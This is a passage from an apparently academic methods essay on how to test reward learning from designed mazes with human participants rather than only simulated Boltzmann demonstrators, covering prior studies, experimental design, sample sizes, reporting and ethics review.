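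Dezfouli and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had done the task without steering, then trained the steering program against this network. In simulation, the program got the network to choose the target square 76.4% of the time. When tested on 157 new people, it got them to choose the target 70% of the time. Measured from an even split of 50%, the effect fell by about a quarter, from 26.4 points to 20. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the people who supplied the training data and those who took the test may explain some of the drop.

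The researchers also trained a steering program against Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards. It steered simulated Q-learners to the target 73.4% of the time, but steered the network trained on human choices there only 58.1% of the time. Measured from 50%, the effect shrank by about two thirds, from 23.4 points to 8.1. This resembles designing a maze for a Boltzmann demonstrator and then using it on people, although the researchers ran this comparison only on the network, not on human participants.

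Another of their experiments compared people's errors with a random baseline. Participants pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one, over 350 trials. They made 11.7 errors on average when a program arranged the symbols to cause mistakes, and 9.5 when the order was random. The researchers recruited the random group first, so differences between the two groups could have contributed to the gap. They also excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, so the result doesn't cover the people who found the task hardest.

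In *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (2024), Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues optimised a task for information, which is closer to environment design. Their 326 participants, recruited online, chose among three options that paid out with different probabilities. The researchers tested which of three models best described how each person decided whether to stick with an option or try another. They randomly assigned people to optimised payout probabilities or to one of ten baseline sets.

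The optimised probabilities were extreme. In one block of trials, two options always gave a reward and the third never did. The optimised tasks left less uncertainty about which model fitted each person, as the simulations had predicted. But they also favoured a different model, in which people mostly pick the best option so far but tend to repeat or avoid their last choice. This model was the best fit for 75 of the 166 people in the optimised group, compared with 22 of the 160 in the baseline group.

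Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups is an unlikely explanation. Valentin and colleagues suggest that people may change their strategy to suit the task, which none of the three models allowed for. As in the hidden-path example, an estimate of the reward can become more certain without becoming more accurate, so a test of environment design has to compare the learned reward with a known one.

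### An experiment with designed mazes

A suitable experiment would give people and Boltzmann demonstrators the same rewards and the same number of demonstrations, in three conditions:

- **Designed mazes.** The design algorithm chooses three mazes one after another, and the demonstrator gives two demonstrations in each.
- **Random mazes.** The program draws three mazes at random, again with two demonstrations in each.
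- **Fixed maze.** The demonstrator gives all six demonstrations in one maze.

The randomly drawn mazes should all have a route to a goal. Comparing them with the fixed maze shows the benefit of variety, and comparing them with the designed mazes shows the benefit of choosing mazes deliberately.

Each participant completes all three conditions and is instructed to pursue a different reward in each. The learner starts from scratch each time and never receives the reward. Because some rewards are easier to learn than others, the researchers also run many Boltzmann demonstrators with each reward that a participant pursues.

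The main score is the regret of the learned reward, averaged over 100 new mazes, on a scale where 0 is the best plan and 1 is random behaviour. The key quantity is the change in advantage:

advantage = regret with random mazes − regret with designed mazes,

change in advantage = advantage with people − advantage with Boltzmann demonstrators.

The figures below are invented to show how this works.

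| Demonstrator | Designed | Random | Fixed | Advantage of designed over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann program | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| People | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Here the change in advantage is −0.05, so the designed mazes lose a third of their simulated advantage but remain the best choice. People are harder to learn from than simulated demonstrators in every condition, and the difference is larger in the designed mazes than in the random ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), a study of simulated conversation partners, cites Li and Ji (2026) as also recommending that simulations be tested by the effects they reproduce.

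A fourth condition could use mazes that an experienced researcher builds by hand. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition on the similar question of whether quantitative models or qualitative psychological principles are better at influencing people's choices. If the handmade mazes worked as well as the algorithm's, few people would need the algorithm.

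### When every participant sees different mazes

The algorithm chooses each maze using the demonstrations so far, so two participants who behave differently will see different mazes. One person's wrong turn in the first maze could lead to an unhelpful second maze that a Boltzmann demonstrator with the same reward never sees. A difference in the final score could then come from how people behave in a given maze or from which mazes they see.

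To tell whether a poor result comes from a person's behaviour or from the mazes the algorithm chose, researchers can save each person's sequence of mazes and run Boltzmann demonstrators through it. If the simulated demonstrators do well where the person did badly, the person's behaviour in those mazes is the problem. If both do badly, the early demonstrations led the algorithm to choose poor mazes. Every participant should also finish with the same one or two mazes, so that researchers can compare people directly.

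Choosing all the mazes in advance would avoid these difficulties. Valentin and colleagues did this with their tasks, except that they switched each person to a prepared set once they had identified the best-fitting model. They argue that a continuously adapting task is harder to build, that participants may notice it adapting and change their behaviour, and that a wrong model of people may do more damage. But researchers can't choose all the mazes in advance if they want to test an adaptive method.

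The program also has to choose quickly enough for participants to finish in one sitting. Small grids or a prepared library of mazes would help. In the key-pressing experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues ran their program in each participant's browser because sending data to a server took too long.

### Practice, order and misunderstandings

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* that researchers can reset a simulated user after each experiment, whereas people carry over what they have learned and become tired or bored. The maze experiment has to allow for this prior learning, fatigue and boredom.

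Participants should practise until they can steer reliably and read the point values. Otherwise, the first condition would mostly measure how quickly they learn the controls. The practice mazes should be simple, because someone who has practised on mazes with hidden paths will search for them later, and the experiment would miss the oversights it is meant to detect.

The three conditions can come in six orders, and equal numbers of participants should get each one. This spreads the effects of practice and tiredness evenly across conditions, but it doesn't fully correct for lessons that carry over in only one direction. A person who discovers a hidden path in a designed maze may check every corner of the random mazes afterwards, while random mazes may teach nothing useful for the designed ones. Researchers can look for this by comparing only the first condition each person completed, or they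 can give each condition to different people, which would take more participants. New colours for each reward would stop participants from applying the old values by mistake.

Researchers should check that participants understand the reward before the first demonstration. Participants could see two marked routes with the point values and say which earns more. Anyone who keeps failing doesn't understand the reward, so their demonstrations can't show how well the learner recovers it. The researchers should set this exclusion rule in advance and never exclude people for poor demonstrations, because the designed mazes may have caused those errors. This check would also have helped explain the outliers in *CRED*'s tabletop task.

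After the last demonstration, it would also help to show both paths to any participant who went to the less valuable goal and ask which is worth more. A correct answer suggests that the participant overlooked a path or made a slip, and a wrong answer suggests that they misunderstood the values.

The simulated demonstrators need a realistic β, which should be estimated from a separate group of people who demonstrate known rewards in random mazes. If β were fitted to the main participants, it would already reflect the errors in designed mazes that the experiment measures. The simulated demonstrators would then behave more like the participants, and the change in advantage would shrink. A few hundred choices give a reasonable estimate. If the true β is 1 and everyone shares it, 400 choices between routes that differ by 1 point are enough to estimate it to within about 0.22. People differ, so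 the real uncertainty would be larger.

After the experiment, the researchers can fit β to the main participants separately in each condition. A lower β in the designed mazes would be direct evidence that those mazes make people less reliable.

### How many participants?

The number depends on how large the effect is compared with how much it varies between people:

standardised effect = average difference between two conditions / standard deviation of that difference across people.

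If designed mazes reduce regret by 0.10 on average and the standard deviation of the reduction is 0.20, the standardised effect is 0.5. For a paired t-test, which compares two scores from the same people, the required number is roughly

n = 7.85 / (standardised effect)² + 2.

A study of this size would detect a real effect 80% of the time (its power) and, if there were no effect, would report one 5% of the time (its significance level). The table uses the exact version of this calculation.

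| People | Smallest standardised effect detected with 80% power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 1.3 | Ghosal and colleagues' study of β |
| 19 | 0.68 | The median in Muslimani and Taylor's review |
| 25 | 0.58 | *CRED* |
| 34 | 0.50 | |
| 128 | 0.25 | |

These studies didn't all use a paired t-test, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a study of each size could detect. *CRED* corrected for multiple comparisons, which reduces power further.

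A small study can exaggerate an effect even when it correctly detects one. With seven participants, a paired difference is significant only if it is at least 0.92 standard deviations in the sample. If the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result in the right direction will exaggerate it by at least 80%.

Detecting the change in advantage usually takes more people than detecting the advantage itself, because the change is usually smaller. In the invented results above, the advantage with people is 0.10. If the standard deviation is 0.20, 34 people are enough to detect it. The change is half as large, 0.05, so detecting it takes about four times as many people, or 128. If the advantage disappeared with people, the change would be 0.15 and 16 people would be enough.

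The simulated demonstrators add little to this number. With 1,000 of them and the same standard deviation, the standard error of the program's average advantage is about 0.006, so running more simulations can't make up for having too few human participants.

A study with 34 people could still report the change, as long as it gave a confidence interval. In this example, the estimate would be −0.05, with a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.02. That interval would be consistent with the advantage being fully intact or mostly gone, so the lack of a significant change would not be evidence that people and Boltzmann demonstrators give the same result.

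Testing each person twice per condition can reduce the number of people needed. Suppose a quarter of the variance in the example comes from lasting differences between people and the rest from chance variation within each session. Averaging two sessions would reduce the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.16, so about 22 people could replace 34. However, the total number of sessions would rise from 34 to 44, and people would be more tired in the later ones.

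If different people did each condition, the study would need many more participants. When people's scores in two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, a paired test with 34 people has the same power as a test comparing two separate groups of 64 each.

The final number of participants also has to be a multiple of six to fit the six orders, so 34 becomes 36 and 128 becomes 132. The study must recruit more people than that to allow for exclusions. If it lost as large a share of its recruits as Gröner and Chiou did, it would have to recruit 92 people to end up with 36.

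### What to report

Readers can judge a comparison between human and simulated demonstrators only if they know what else differed between the two conditions. The following details would be enough to judge the comparison and repeat the experiment.

| Part of the study | Details |
|---|---|
| Reward | The exact numbers, what participants saw of them, and how payment depended on them |
| Participants | How many people joined, dropped out and failed each check; their experience; whether any belonged to the researchers' own laboratory |
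| Simulated demonstrators | The formula, β, the scale of the reward, and where β came from |
| Mazes | The rule for choosing them, any that the researchers ruled out, and each participant's full sequence |
| Procedure | Practice, order of conditions, number of demonstrations, time taken and waiting time between mazes |
| Sample size | The smallest effect the study was meant to detect, and the assumed standard deviation |
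| Results | Scores in every condition for people and programs, using the same kind of average; the change in advantage with its confidence interval; every participant's score |
| Changes to the plan | Anything the researchers altered after seeing data, including results from a pilot |

### Cost, ethics review and the place of simulation

Human participants are expensive compared with simulated ones. Bignold and colleagues created 36 simulated advisers for a program learning to drive a car out of a valley. The advisers differed in how often they gave advice and how often it was correct, each from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. Each adviser was run 100 times, for 3,600 runs in all. If people gave the advice instead, at 45 minutes per run and $12 an hour, their pay alone would come to $32,400.

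The maze experiment needs far fewer sessions. At the same rate and length, paying participants would cost $324 for 36 people and $1,188 for 132. Building a clear interface, running a pilot and dealing with exclusions would probably cost more than those payments. A study with a physical robot or trained specialists would be much more expensive.

Bignold and colleagues count avoiding ethics review among the advantages of simulation, because review takes time and can cost money. That is a fair reason to do early debugging without people, but it doesn't justify leaving them out altogether. Ethics committees approved the experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues and by Valentin and colleagues, and even the eight-person rating study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. A maze task in which participants are told what to aim for poses little risk and reveals little about them. Learning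 people's own preferences needs more care, since it produces a record of what a particular person wants. Review can also catch unfair pay, or a study too small to justify taking up people's time.

A sensible plan would use simulation first and bring in people once the method is stable:

1. **Debug with a well-specified simulation.** The researchers fix any faults in the mathematics or code before going further.
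2. **Screen with demonstrators that break the model.** The researchers vary β and the rate of overlooked paths, much as Bignold and colleagues varied accuracy and availability. This shows how many errors it takes to remove the advantage of designed mazes. It can't show how many errors people make. The researchers should also run the planned analysis on simulated data to check that it would detect such a loss.
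3. **Run a pilot with about 12 people.** Its purpose is to find confusing instructions, measure how much scores vary, and see where people go wrong in designed mazes. A pilot this small gives a poor estimate of the advantage. The separate group for fitting β can take part at this stage.
4. **Revise the model of people if necessary.** Dezfouli and colleagues suggest retraining the model on behaviour from the optimised task and repeating until people behave as intended. They expect this to converge in many cases but haven't proved it.
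5. **Fix the method and run the main experiment with new people.** Reusing the pilot participants would test the method on the people it was adjusted to.
6. **Repeat the test in a different task.** *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a way of using human knowledge that worked for all types of users in a grid world but was ineffective in the video game Infinite Mario, even with experts.

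Not every paper has to complete all six stages. A new proof or a faster algorithm can be useful with simulated results alone if its authors claim only what the simulation tested. A claim that designed mazes save people's time requires at least the fifth stage.
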